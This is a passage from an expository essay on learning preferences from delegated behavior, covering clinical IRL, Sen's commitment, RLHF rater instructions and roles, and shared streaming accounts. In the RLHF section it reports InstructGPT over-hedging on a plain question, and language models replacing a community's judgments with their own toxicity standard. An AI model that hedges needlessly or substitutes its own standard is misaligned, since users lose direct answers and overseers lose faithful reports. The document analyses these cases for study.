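In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption, although two of them also worked on the 2024 study. They assume that doctors choose well and that unusual decisions reflect something missing from the record. In their example, doctors give one treatment to the quarter of patients whose blood pressure is low and another to the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL will conclude that the second treatment is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

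Their method first infers a single reward for all patients. It then looks for the smallest adjustment to that reward, separately for each patient's stay, that would make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. They applied it to 1,684 intensive-care admissions for hypotension, with about 100,000 hourly decisions:

| What the learner sees | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
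|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The high match rates are less impressive than they look, because the method is tested on the same decisions used to fit each adjustment. It reached 90 percent even when its only input was the time. The size of the adjustment is more informative. It shrank by more than half when the learner was given all the measurements, so it seems to track how much relevant information is missing.

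The adjustment does not show what information is missing. Benac and colleagues mention bedside assessments and circumstances specific to the patient, but the missing information could also be a family's insistence on further treatment, a shortage of nurses or the habits of the doctor on duty. A bedside assessment or a patient's own request could bring the decision closer to what is good for her, but a staff shortage would not. An analyst who treats every adjustment as medical insight will mistake some of the hospital's problems for the patients' needs.

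#### Whose reward is it?

In the formula, the patient's interest should enter through G. But doctors act on their own view of that interest, which hospital practice affects. Hospital practice also affects P, because ignoring a protocol can have consequences. Most of these studies draw on a single hospital in Boston, so the decisions they record were all made under its routines. Comparing hospitals with different protocols could show which decisions depend on local practice, but it would not reveal a difference between what doctors everywhere think is best and what patients want.

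One way to reduce the influence of routine is to use doctors' judgments of how treatment went instead of their actions. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays and score each from 1 to 5. They then learned a reward that ranks treatment courses according to those scores. The scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other. Patients tended to spend more days without organ support when their treatment was closer to that recommended under the learned reward.

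This recovers the doctor's written view more directly, but it is still the doctor's view. The scores also reflect judgments built into the scoring guide, which gives every patient who dies a 1 or a 2. A woman who refused further treatment and died as she wished would therefore score lower than one who survived with severe complications she had hoped to avoid.

Replacing the doctor's judgment with a single goal that patients clearly have does not solve the problem either. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained a system only to reduce pain, and found that the actions it recommended were associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge. A system trained to improve survival as well did better. Patients would differ in how they weigh pain against survival, and their doctors' behavior does not show what each patient would choose.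 Some systems therefore represent doctor and patient separately. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes methods in which each has explicit preferences about matters such as cost, efficacy and side effects, and simulated negotiators look for a treatment acceptable to both. These methods require someone to ask patients about their preferences.

### Commitment and the worker's own welfare

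Work can also be poor evidence of what is good for the worker. Sen (1977) gave a general reason in *Rational Fools*, where he argued that people do not pursue their own interest in everything they do.

Suppose a nurse stays for an hour after her shift, unpaid, with a frightened patient. If she stays out of sympathy, staying may well be best for her. But if she stays out of commitment even though she would be happier at home, she knowingly chooses against her own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes Sen's description of choice as a possible compromise among considerations "of which personal welfare may be just one".

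An economist who defines preference as whatever people choose, and then counts people as better off when they get what they prefer, will wrongly conclude that the committed nurse benefits from her unpaid hour. Commitment matters especially at work, because no employer can supervise and reward every bit of effort. Sen thought organizations therefore depend on people who do more than their incentives require.

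Defenders of revealed preference reply that their theory does not need to explain why people choose as they do. A preference ranking summarizes some choices and helps predict other choices. If the nurse cares about duty, duty is one of the things she ranks, and her choices can be as consistent as anyone's. On this view, Sen's argument counts only against careless use of the theory.

This reply is largely right about prediction. If staying lowers the nurse's own reward by 2 units and duty adds 3, she will stay 73 percent of the time, and an analyst who knows only the total of 1 can still predict that. But the reply loses the link to welfare that made revealed preference useful for deciding what is good for people. A hospital that took the total as a sign of what she enjoys might schedule her for longer shifts. In *Rational Fools*, Sen also anticipates the attempt to settle the matter by definition,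 and says his criticisms do not depend on what we call rational.

People may not always weigh duty against other considerations. A nurse who would never falsify a chart would refuse any bribe to do so, but any reward function with a finite weight on honesty implies that a large enough bribe would probably change her mind. An analyst can approximate her by making the weight very large, but her ordinary behavior will not show how large it has to be, because nobody offers her bribes.

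A worker's commitment can make her behavior better evidence about the beneficiary, even though it hides her own welfare. A nurse who stays with patients out of duty to them reveals a good deal about which patients need company, provided she judges their needs well, whereas one who stays only when the pay is good reveals little. If the nurse is committed to the hospital's rules instead, her behavior is evidence of what those rules require.

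### When the mixture is harmless

Analysts often don't need to know whose reward they have recovered. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) distinguishes copying someone's actions, achieving the same results, and understanding the behavior. A taxi company predicting where its cabs will be, or a hospital pharmacy deciding how much of a drug to stock, only has to predict actions under familiar conditions.

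The same goes for a system that takes over a job under the same conditions, if the principal was satisfied with how people did it. Even then, the system may copy things that served only the worker. A tired nurse might skip a check that rarely finds anything, because the effort, C, is high at four in the morning. A system that learned from her would undervalue the check, although a machine does not get tired and could do it every time. If the system separated her effort from the goal, it could do the job better than she did.

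Chang and colleagues prefer learning goals to copying rules for a similar reason. A rule such as "give a vasopressor when blood pressure is low" is useless in a hospital that treats patients differently, whereas the goal of keeping blood pressure above 65 still applies. But a learned goal carries over safely only if it is the beneficiary's own. If it partly reflects one hospital's protocols or fear of lawsuits, a system that pursues it elsewhere will impose that hospital's concerns on other hospitals' patients.

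The distinction matters most when someone uses the inferred reward to decide what is good for a particular person, such as which route to offer a driver on her day off, which shifts a nurse would like, or how long to keep a patient on a ventilator. It also matters when companies train AI systems on the judgments of paid raters, who also do delegated work. Observing a worker off duty or under different pay can help isolate her own preferences, but someone usually has to ask the patient to learn what the patient wants.

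## Raters who judge AI answers for someone else

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare possible answers, and use the comparisons to train a language model, a system that writes text by predicting which words come next. The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

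1. Raters write good answers to sample requests, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces between four and nine answers to each of many other requests, and a rater ranks them. OpenAI then fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. The language model practices on further requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

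Fitting the reward model assumes that raters follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and that an answer's score is its value to the rater, so the scores can at best recover the raters' effective reward. The rater is the actor, OpenAI is the principal, and the user is the beneficiary. The rater never meets the user and sees only the text of the request. If a son is asking on behalf of his mother, the rater is judging for a user who is also acting for someone else.

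### What OpenAI told its raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to infer what the writer of each request wanted, and to skip the request if the task was very unclear. Its instructions for the final evaluations defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask. In borderline cases, however, the instructions told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive if they had the same task themselves. A rater who likes long answers may then assume that users do too, much as relatives often assume that patients want what they would want themselves.

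Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters could misread what users intended. Raters also couldn't see where an answer would appear. Early in the project, they judged whether answers were potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answers.

The instructions also changed with OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and to do the opposite in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore rank the same two answers differently at different stages, even though nothing about the user had changed.

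InstructGPT sometimes hedges too much, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball, though the researchers think the pumpkin would probably explode.

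Suppose users prefer a direct answer by 1 unit, and raters know this, but the instructions add 2 units to the appeal of a hedged one. Raters will choose the hedged answer 73 percent of the time, and the reward model will score it 1 unit higher. Training can then magnify the error. OpenAI penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting point. If the penalty has weight w, optimal training multiplies the model's original odds of giving the hedged answer by exp(1/w). With w = 0.2, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would hedge more than 99 percent of the time after training.

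Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they used the preferences of raters, of the researchers themselves, and of OpenAI's customers. The raters' judgments depended partly on their instructions and on this being a paid job. The researchers wrote those instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. The customers wrote most of the requests used to train the reward model. A customer may want something that its own users do not, such as a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

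They also tested whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular raters. It predicted the choices of raters whose data it was trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other raters 69.6 percent. The small gap suggests that the model did not depend much on which raters it learned from. But all the raters were judging on users' behalf, so the test could not detect a mistake about users that the raters shared.

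A company can avoid some of this by asking users directly. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two answers, and presume that OpenAI will train a future reward model on these choices. The rater is then the person the answer is for, unless the user is asking on someone else's behalf.

Another option is to tell raters more about the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, six raters read a description of a user before comparing two answers to a coding request. They were told to choose the answer that served this user better and to ignore which was correct. The description makes it much clearer whom the raters are judging for. But there was no real user who could confirm whether they had chosen well.

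### Three roles for a rater

Raters could also have a job other than working out what users want. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect. The role affects how a company should instruct raters, check their work and combine their ratings:

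| Role | Typical question | Suitable check | How to combine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' own ratings, or among raters | One verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement, since the community may be divided | The share of raters who say yes |
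| Authority | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither kind of agreement, since raters are free to differ | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The raters' role also affects whom to hire. Designers who want raters to extend the designers' own judgment should choose people who think as they do. If the raters are meant to have authority of their own, they need to be a random, representative group. If they are meant to provide evidence, designers need experts for questions of fact, and either a representative sample or people who know the community well for questions of opinion.

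Coyne describes three things that can go wrong when a company mixes these roles. The parts of the process can work against each other, for example if a company wants to learn a community's standards but dismisses raters who disagree with its staff. Raters can also be unsure which standard to apply. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could reasonably wonder whether to judge harm by company policy, by community standards or by conscience. Some will do each, and the reward model will learn from a mix of the three. Finally, a company can misdescribe the process. If it says that representative raters decided how its system behaves but overrules them, it appears to share responsibility for harm that is still almost entirely its own.

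Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, mainly because Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected raters who agreed with them. Yet they also told raters to infer what users wanted, which sounds more like evidence. Coyne considers the two roles compatible if designers want raters to track something else, such as a community's standards, but the designers should then choose raters who are good at tracking it. OpenAI instead looked for applicants who agreed with its researchers at least about 75 percent of the time on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. It could have tested how well applicants judged what users wanted by giving them requests whose writers had already said which answer they preferred.

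No row in the table quite fits a rater who is trying to work out what one user meant, because the rater's judgment is evidence about the wishes of an individual rather than a community. Agreement among raters is also a poor check here, since they may all misread the request in the same way.

Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality a company wants in its system. Raters could extend the designers' own judgments about tone, other raters could supply evidence about medical doses, and a representative group could decide when the system should refuse to discuss politics. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict, but raters would at least know whose judgment to give.

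### Predicting what another group would say

Raters can stand in for other people only if they know how those people would judge. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues tested this in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), using 2,310 YouTube comments on American cable news. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend the other two groups.

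The table compares the majority verdicts of different groups. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce. "Own opinion" shows how well the predicting group's own reactions matched those of the target group, and "prediction" shows how well its predictions matched them:

| Target group | Predicting group | General comments: own opinion | General comments: prediction | Abortion: own opinion | Abortion: prediction |
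|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Trying to predict another group's judgments made almost no difference to raters' agreement with that group on general comments. On comments about abortion, it could reduce agreement. Independents' own reactions to those comments were a better guide to what offended Republicans than their predictions were, and Republicans' own reactions were likewise a better guide to what offended independents. These results call for some caution because a group's verdict on a comment could rest on as few as six people. On comments about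 guns, agreement was close to zero for nearly every comparison, so the low agreement there is weak evidence about prediction in particular.

The predictions also show that raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Republicans and Independents largely agreed about which comments on abortion would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, but neither group's predictions matched what Democrats said any better than chance. A company that hired only Republicans and Independents to judge on Democrats' behalf would have seen consistent ratings and had no sign that they were wrong.

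Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, call the method *vicarious annotation*. They suggest using it to find out which groups others can represent well, so that a company can recruit fewer people from those groups. In the same data, they found that Republicans agreed with each other more when predicting what would offend other groups than when saying what they themselves found offensive. A shared stereotype could cause this, since people who hold it will give similar answers whether or not it is accurate.

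Hiring more raters helps only up to a point. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat each rater's prediction as an estimate of a group's average judgment. If k raters each make predictions with variance V, and the correlation between their errors is γ, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Suppose raters underestimate the share of women who would find a comment toxic by 10 percentage points on average, their predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and γ = 0.25. The typical error is then 22 points with one rater and 15 with ten, and it never falls below 14, however many raters are added.

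Amin and colleagues tested people's predictions of how members of a group would rate 120 online comments. At least 50 members of that group had rated each comment for themselves. People underestimated how many members of a group would find a comment toxic. They were less accurate about groups they did not belong to, especially when women predicted men's judgments.

Language models often did better. A single estimate of women's judgments from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is less surprising given that one woman's opinion is weak evidence of what share of women agree with her. The models did worse on narrower or smaller groups, and people were better than most models at recognizing which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

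Letting the models reason at length before answering did not reliably improve their estimates and sometimes made them much worse. The models tended to stop estimating how many people would object and apply a general definition of toxicity instead. In Coyne's terms, they replaced evidence about a community's views with a standard of their own.

All of these experiments concern groups, but a person who sends a request to an AI assistant may want something unusual for their group. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) is closer to that situation because it compared outside readers' labels for posts with the writers' own. Six people and five language models labeled the emotions in each post. Their agreement with the writers (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, and the language models did better than the people on most emotions. Recognizing an emotion and knowing which answer someone would prefer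 are different tasks, but both require readers to infer a stranger's state of mind from a short text.

### Ratings without a stable preference

Raters may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF often treats raters' answers as preferences when they are not. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

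Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored answers from AI systems. When the same person scored nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone scored exactly the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57 percent of these cases, and in 32 percent had made one up on the spot, depending on what came to mind.

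In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests.

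This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the consistent raters are right. Removing raters at random would change some verdicts too, and someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent without making fine distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

Tests of consistency can detect raters who have no stable preferences, but not raters who consistently report someone else's. A rater who always applies company policy, or always assumes that users want long answers, would pass every such test. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the designers meant something else.

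A rater can also look inconsistent while having a clear idea of what each user wants. One person in PRISM scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues think the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But a paid rater who pictured a teacher asking the question on Monday and a teenage fan asking it on Friday might give the same two scores. Repeating the question would show that the scores vary, but someone would have to ask the teacher or the fan to find out whether either score was right.

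## Separating the people behind a shared account

A record can also look inconsistent because two people produced it. A father who watches war films and a daughter who watches cartoons on his account look to the streaming service like one customer with puzzling tastes. Account sharing is common. Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!*, cite a survey of 5,721 people in the United Kingdom and the United States in which 65 percent shared a Netflix account.

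### Why an average can suit nobody

Suppose the service somehow knew how many stars the father and daughter would give to three programs:

| Program | Father | Daughter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| War film | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Cartoon | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Travel show | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The travel show has the highest average, but it is nobody's favorite. *User identification for enhancing IP-TV recommendation* (2016) similarly warns that recommendations for a group may not match any member's interests. If the service can suggest two programs, it should suggest the war film and the cartoon instead.

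A recommender that learns from viewing records also gives more weight to whoever watches more. If the father does 80 percent of the viewing, the weighted average is 4.2 for the war film, 3.5 for the travel show and 1.8 for the cartoon, so the daughter will see mostly war films.

The average can sometimes be a good guide. If the two of them are watching together, the travel show may well be the best choice, but the service would have to know that they are together. The average may also be a good guide for much household spending, where one purchase has to suit everybody.

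### Identifying members from their ratings

In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the people sharing an account using only their star ratings of films. They described each film by a set of numbers, called features, derived from all customers' ratings. They assumed that a person's rating is a weighted sum of these features, plus a constant and random noise, where the weights represent the person's taste.

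Suppose there is only one feature, c, which runs from 0 for films aimed at adults to 1 for films aimed at children. The father gives each film 5 − 4c stars and his daughter gives it 1 + 4c. On a graph of stars against c, their ratings form two lines that cross in the middle. If they have both rated films of every kind, the single line that best fits all the ratings is flat, so a recommender that models the account as one viewer will predict 3 stars for every film.

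With more features, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, which mathematicians call subspaces. The method that Zhang and colleagues relied on most, expectation maximization (EM), looks for them in four steps:

1. Assign each rated film at random to one of two members.
2. Find the taste that best fits each member's films.
3. Reassign each film to the member whose taste better predicts its rating.
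4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The output includes each member's tastes and a list of their films, but not their names. Films near the point where the lines cross are hard to assign because both members would give them about 3 stars.

To decide whether an account is shared at all, Zhang and colleagues compare how well one taste and two tastes fit its ratings. Two tastes always fit at least as well as one, so they flag the account only if the improvement is large enough:

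MSE₁ − MSE₂ > τ × log(m) / m

MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the mean squared errors with one and two tastes, m is the number of ratings, and τ sets how cautious the test is. If the father and daughter have rated an even spread of films, MSE₁ is 1.33 and MSE₂ is 0, so the account is easy to flag as shared.

But suppose the father rates only films with c below 0.3 and his daughter only those above 0.7. All their ratings then lie between 3.8 and 5 stars, and MSE₁ is just 0.12, which ordinary noise could hide. These films would be easy to divide between two people, but the ratings are barely evidence that there are two. One person who loved both war films and cartoons would give the same ratings.

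#### Results on known households

Zhang and colleagues tested four methods on 272 two-person households from a 2011 competition, whose data showed who had given each rating. They merged each household's ratings into one account and withheld the names from the methods. They also made 300 artificial accounts by pairing random Netflix customers. EM and an algebraic method called GPCA both look for subspaces, while K-means and spectral clustering simply group similar films with similar ratings. The table shows how well each method distinguished the merged accounts from the same people's separate ones, on a scale where 0.5 is as good as guessing and 1 is perfect:

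| Method | Real households | Netflix pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GPCA | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| K-means | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Spectral clustering | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The 0.98 is inflated because Zhang and colleagues picked the Netflix customers from accounts that their own tests had already classified as single-user, which made them easier to recognize as such. Random strangers may also differ more in taste than people who live together.

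Spectral clustering was bad at detecting shared accounts, but it was the best of the four methods at dividing films between two known members. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people in these households tend to watch different kinds of films.

Even so, dividing the films between members was difficult in real households. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues randomly split single people's ratings between two fictitious members and ran EM on the result. Against this baseline, EM did significantly better than chance in 41 percent of real households and 88 percent of the Netflix pairs. It did worst when members had similar tastes, which is when separating them matters least for recommendations. In the difficult households they examined, EM could still assign some films with confidence because one member's taste predicted the rating much better than the other's.

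#### The 4,072 flagged accounts

Zhang and colleagues then looked for shared accounts among about 54,000 Netflix customers who had rated at least 500 films. A standard statistical criterion classified 17,558 of the accounts, or 32 percent, as shared. A more cautious method, which flagged only accounts whose ratings fit two tastes unusually well, found 4,072, or 7 percent. Nobody knows how many of these accounts were shared, and the fourfold difference shows how much the estimate depends on the threshold.

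The researchers inspected some of the flagged accounts by hand. In one, the films that EM assigned most confidently to one viewer included *Finding Nemo* and *Lilo & Stitch*, and half of those it assigned to the other were dramas, which suggested a child and an adult. But the account had given only one or two stars to seven of the supposed adult's eight films. An adult might watch a lot of dramas and dislike them, but the account could also belong to one person who prefers family films and whose taste the linear model fits badly.

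False alarms are a bigger problem when few accounts are shared. Zhang and colleagues report that their method can find about 70 percent of shared accounts, but 40 percent of the accounts it selects then have only one user. A third of the accounts in their tests were shared, so the method wrongly selected about 23 percent of the single-user accounts. If only a tenth of a service's accounts were shared, the same error rates would mean that three quarters of the selected accounts had only one user.

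#### Using the result

Even when a service has separated the members correctly, it may still be unclear which member is watching. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the list of recommendations among the members. If the list has room for six films and the account has two members, the service would show the three best films for each.

They tested this on the 272 households, using each person's top three films among the held-back ratings. EM's lists contained 14 percent more of these films than lists based on a single taste, but its predictions of individual ratings were about 14 percent worse. Most films lie near the crossing point, where one taste estimated from all the ratings is more reliable than two tastes estimated from parts of them. Blending each member's estimated taste with the account's overall taste improved both results.

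### Identifying members from when they watch

Many services have no ratings to work with, only a log of what each account played and when. *User identification within a shared account* uses logs from television set-top boxes, and assumes that members differ both in what they watch and in when they watch it, for example after dinner or on weekends. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) describes the steps:

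1. Divide the day into periods, and treat everything the account watched in one period as the choices of one "virtual user".
2. Merge virtual users who watched similar things. Each merged user stands for one member.
3. Recommend programs to each member based on what similar members of other accounts watched.

The recommendations were three to eight times better than those of a standard method that treats each account as one person. This does not show that the method correctly identified the people sharing each account. A woman who lives alone and watches news at breakfast and thrillers at night would also get better recommendations if the service treated her as two people.

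Separating viewers by time of day fails when several people watch at the same hour. If the father chooses 80 percent of what the family watches at nine in the evening and his daughter chooses the rest, attributing every program in that period to him will be wrong for one program in five. It will be wrong more often during the school holidays, when she stays up later.

Testing on randomly chosen data can make time of use look more informative than it is. The 2011 competition gave contestants some ratings labeled with the household member who gave them, and asked them to identify who gave the others. If an analyst chooses the hidden ratings or programs at random, the labeled data will often include something the same person watched half an hour earlier or later. A service trying to identify who has just turned on the television doesn't have those labels. A more realistic approach would be to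 train a method on past months and test it on the following weeks, after some of the family's habits have changed.

Yang, Sarkhel and colleagues point out that a service also has to identify the person when it makes a recommendation. Whether it should act on a guess depends on how sure it is. If it is 80 percent sure that the father is watching, filling all six places with war films gives the viewer an average of 4.8 suitable suggestions, compared with three if it divides the list. However, filling the list with war films also leaves a 20 percent chance that the daughter is watching and will find nothing she likes.

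Instead of dividing the day into fixed periods, a service can try to work out who was responsible for each session, a series of programs or songs played in one sitting. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2018. As Ma, Ren and colleagues, in *π-Net*, describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Build a network of items and use random walks through it to give each session a numerical description.
2. Group the sessions by user on the basis of these descriptions.
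3. Score each possible recommendation by a weighted sum of how well it suits the user and how well it suits the account as a whole.

By grouping sessions, the service can recognize the father at any hour, as long as he watches the same kinds of things. The method will probably work less well when he hands his daughter the remote halfway through a session or when they watch together. Including the account's overall preferences limits the errors caused by grouping sessions wrongly, much like the blend that worked for Zhang and colleagues.

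### Recommending without identifying anyone

*Top-N recommendation for shared accounts* (Verstrepen and Goethals, 2015) addresses the case where a service has only a list of the items an account has chosen, with no ratings, times or devices. It adapts *item-based* recommenders, which look for items similar to those on the list. Two items count as similar if the same accounts tend to choose both.

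Suppose a family has watched three war films, two cartoons and one gardening program. The service is considering four new programs:

- a war film, with a similarity of 0.6 to each of the three war films
- a cartoon, with a similarity of 0.7 to each of the two cartoons
- a family adventure, with a similarity of 0.4 to each war film and cartoon
- a gardening program, with a similarity of 0.8 to the one they have watched

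All other similarities are zero. The table shows three ways to score the new programs, using only the items in the record that each one resembles:

| New program | Sum of similarities | Average similarity | Sum divided by square root of number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| War film | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| Cartoon | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Family adventure | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Gardening program | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

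The sum favors the family adventure, which is only slightly similar to each thing the family has watched. This is the same problem as with the travel show. The average avoids it but ranks gardening first because of a single viewing. Dividing by the square root is a compromise that favors close matches but still gives some weight to how often the family has watched similar things.

One member can still dominate the list. If the father had watched twelve war films instead of three, a new war film would score 2.08, and the service could fill the whole list with war films. To prevent this, the service can set aside the part of the record that supports each recommendation before choosing the next one. After recommending a war film, it would ignore the war films already in the record and pick the cartoon, then the gardening program.

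This approach works even when the number of people using the account is unknown. Nurjanah, Putra and Rismala (2018), who implemented Verstrepen and Goethals's method, give the example of three people in a household who buy from an online bookstore through one account. A single reader with three interests would benefit from the same varied list. But the method doesn't identify any individual's preferences, so it can't improve the suggestions when the current shopper is known. It may also keep a place on the list for something a guest watched once.

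Item-based recommenders may suit shared accounts even without such changes. *Quantifying the multi-user account problem for collaborative filtering based recommender systems* (2009) compared them with *user-based* recommenders, which find accounts with similar records and suggest what those accounts chose. Shared accounts made the user-based predictions significantly worse but had little effect on the item-based ones. This makes sense because a new cartoon still resembles the daughter's cartoons whatever else is in the record, while the family's account may not resemble any other.

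Sharing can still distort the similarities between items. If many families watch both war films and cartoons through shared accounts, an item-based recommender may treat the two as related and suggest cartoons to a war film fan who lives alone.

### Sequence models with hidden members

Neither kind of recommender pays attention to the order in which people watch things. Sequence models do, and try to predict the next item from the ones before it. When Ma and colleagues developed π-Net in 2019, they wanted to make such predictions for families who share a smart TV. The input is a sequence of entertainment and educational programs, and π-Net works in four steps:

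1. A neural network reads each sequence and summarizes it after every program.
2. A filter divides the summary among K hidden members.
3. The model passes useful information between the two kinds of programs, since a child who watches Mickey Mouse may also like an educational program with Disney characters.
4. The model gives every available program a probability of being next.

The filter updates its summary for each hidden member with a gate g between 0 and 1:

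member's summary = g × new information + (1 − g) × previous summary

If a father and daughter share an account, watching a cartoon should ideally change the summary of the daughter's preferences a lot and the summary of her father's hardly at all. Ma and colleagues set the number of users, K, in advance because services rarely know how many people use an account.

Later models kept the assumption that every account has the same number of members. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight yet Fine-grained*, argue that earlier models did not identify which member was responsible for each program. Their model, LightGC²N, divides its description of an account into one part per hidden member and compares each part with each program. But it still uses one setting for the number of members in all accounts, so if that setting is four, it treats both a man who lives alone and a family of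 six as four people.

#### Inferring the number of members

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DisenReason*, try to infer how many people use each account. Their model works as follows:

1. Give each program and account a numerical description, based on which accounts watched which programs.
2. Treat the account's viewing sequence as a signal, and use a Fourier transform to split it into slow and fast patterns, much as one can split a sound into low and high notes. Cheng and colleagues expect some members to have stable, long-term habits and others to watch in short bursts.
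3. Combine these patterns, giving more weight to the informative ones, into a single description of the account.
4. Extract a description of one member from it, subtract that, and extract the next member from what remains.
5. Stop when a new member is too similar to the previous one.
6. Average the members' descriptions, and use the result together with the account's own description to predict the next program.

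One weakness is that slow and fast patterns need not come from different people, since a single person may watch the news every evening and a whole drama series in one weekend. The stopping rule also tends to merge siblings with similar tastes. The published algorithm can never conclude that an account has only one user, because it has to compare two members before it can stop and it counts both.

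The last step partly brings back the problem of averaging. The model's scores are a linear function of the averaged description, so each program's score is the average of the scores it would get from each member, plus a term for the account as a whole. A travel show that everyone likes moderately could therefore rank above the war film and the cartoon. Training can counteract this by giving a strong match with one member a very high score, but the output is still one list for the whole account.

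Cheng and colleagues tested the model on smart TV logs and on Amazon records. The table shows how often the item that actually came next was among a model's top five suggestions:

| Model | Number of users assumed | Educational TV | Entertainment TV | Amazon movies | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π-Net | Fixed | 25.1% | 67.0% | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| LightGC²N | Fixed | 61.4% | 79.3% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
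| Best ordinary sequence model | One | 54.9% | 73.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| DisenReason | Inferred | 63.4% | 81.9% | 49.1% | 49.6% |

DisenReason did best on all four, but beat the best competitor by at most 2.6 percentage points. Its largest relative gain was 12.6 percent on educational TV, on a measure that also rewards ranking the right program near the top of the list.

Assuming that an account has several members did not guarantee better predictions. Cheng and colleagues tested six ordinary models, and π-Net did worse than each of them on all four datasets. LightGC²N beat the ordinary models on the television data but not on the Amazon data.

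### Do better predictions mean correct separation?

Cheng and colleagues attribute DisenReason's advantage over LightGC²N to inferring the real number of users behind each account. But they did not report results for a version of DisenReason with a fixed number of users, and the two models differ in many other ways.

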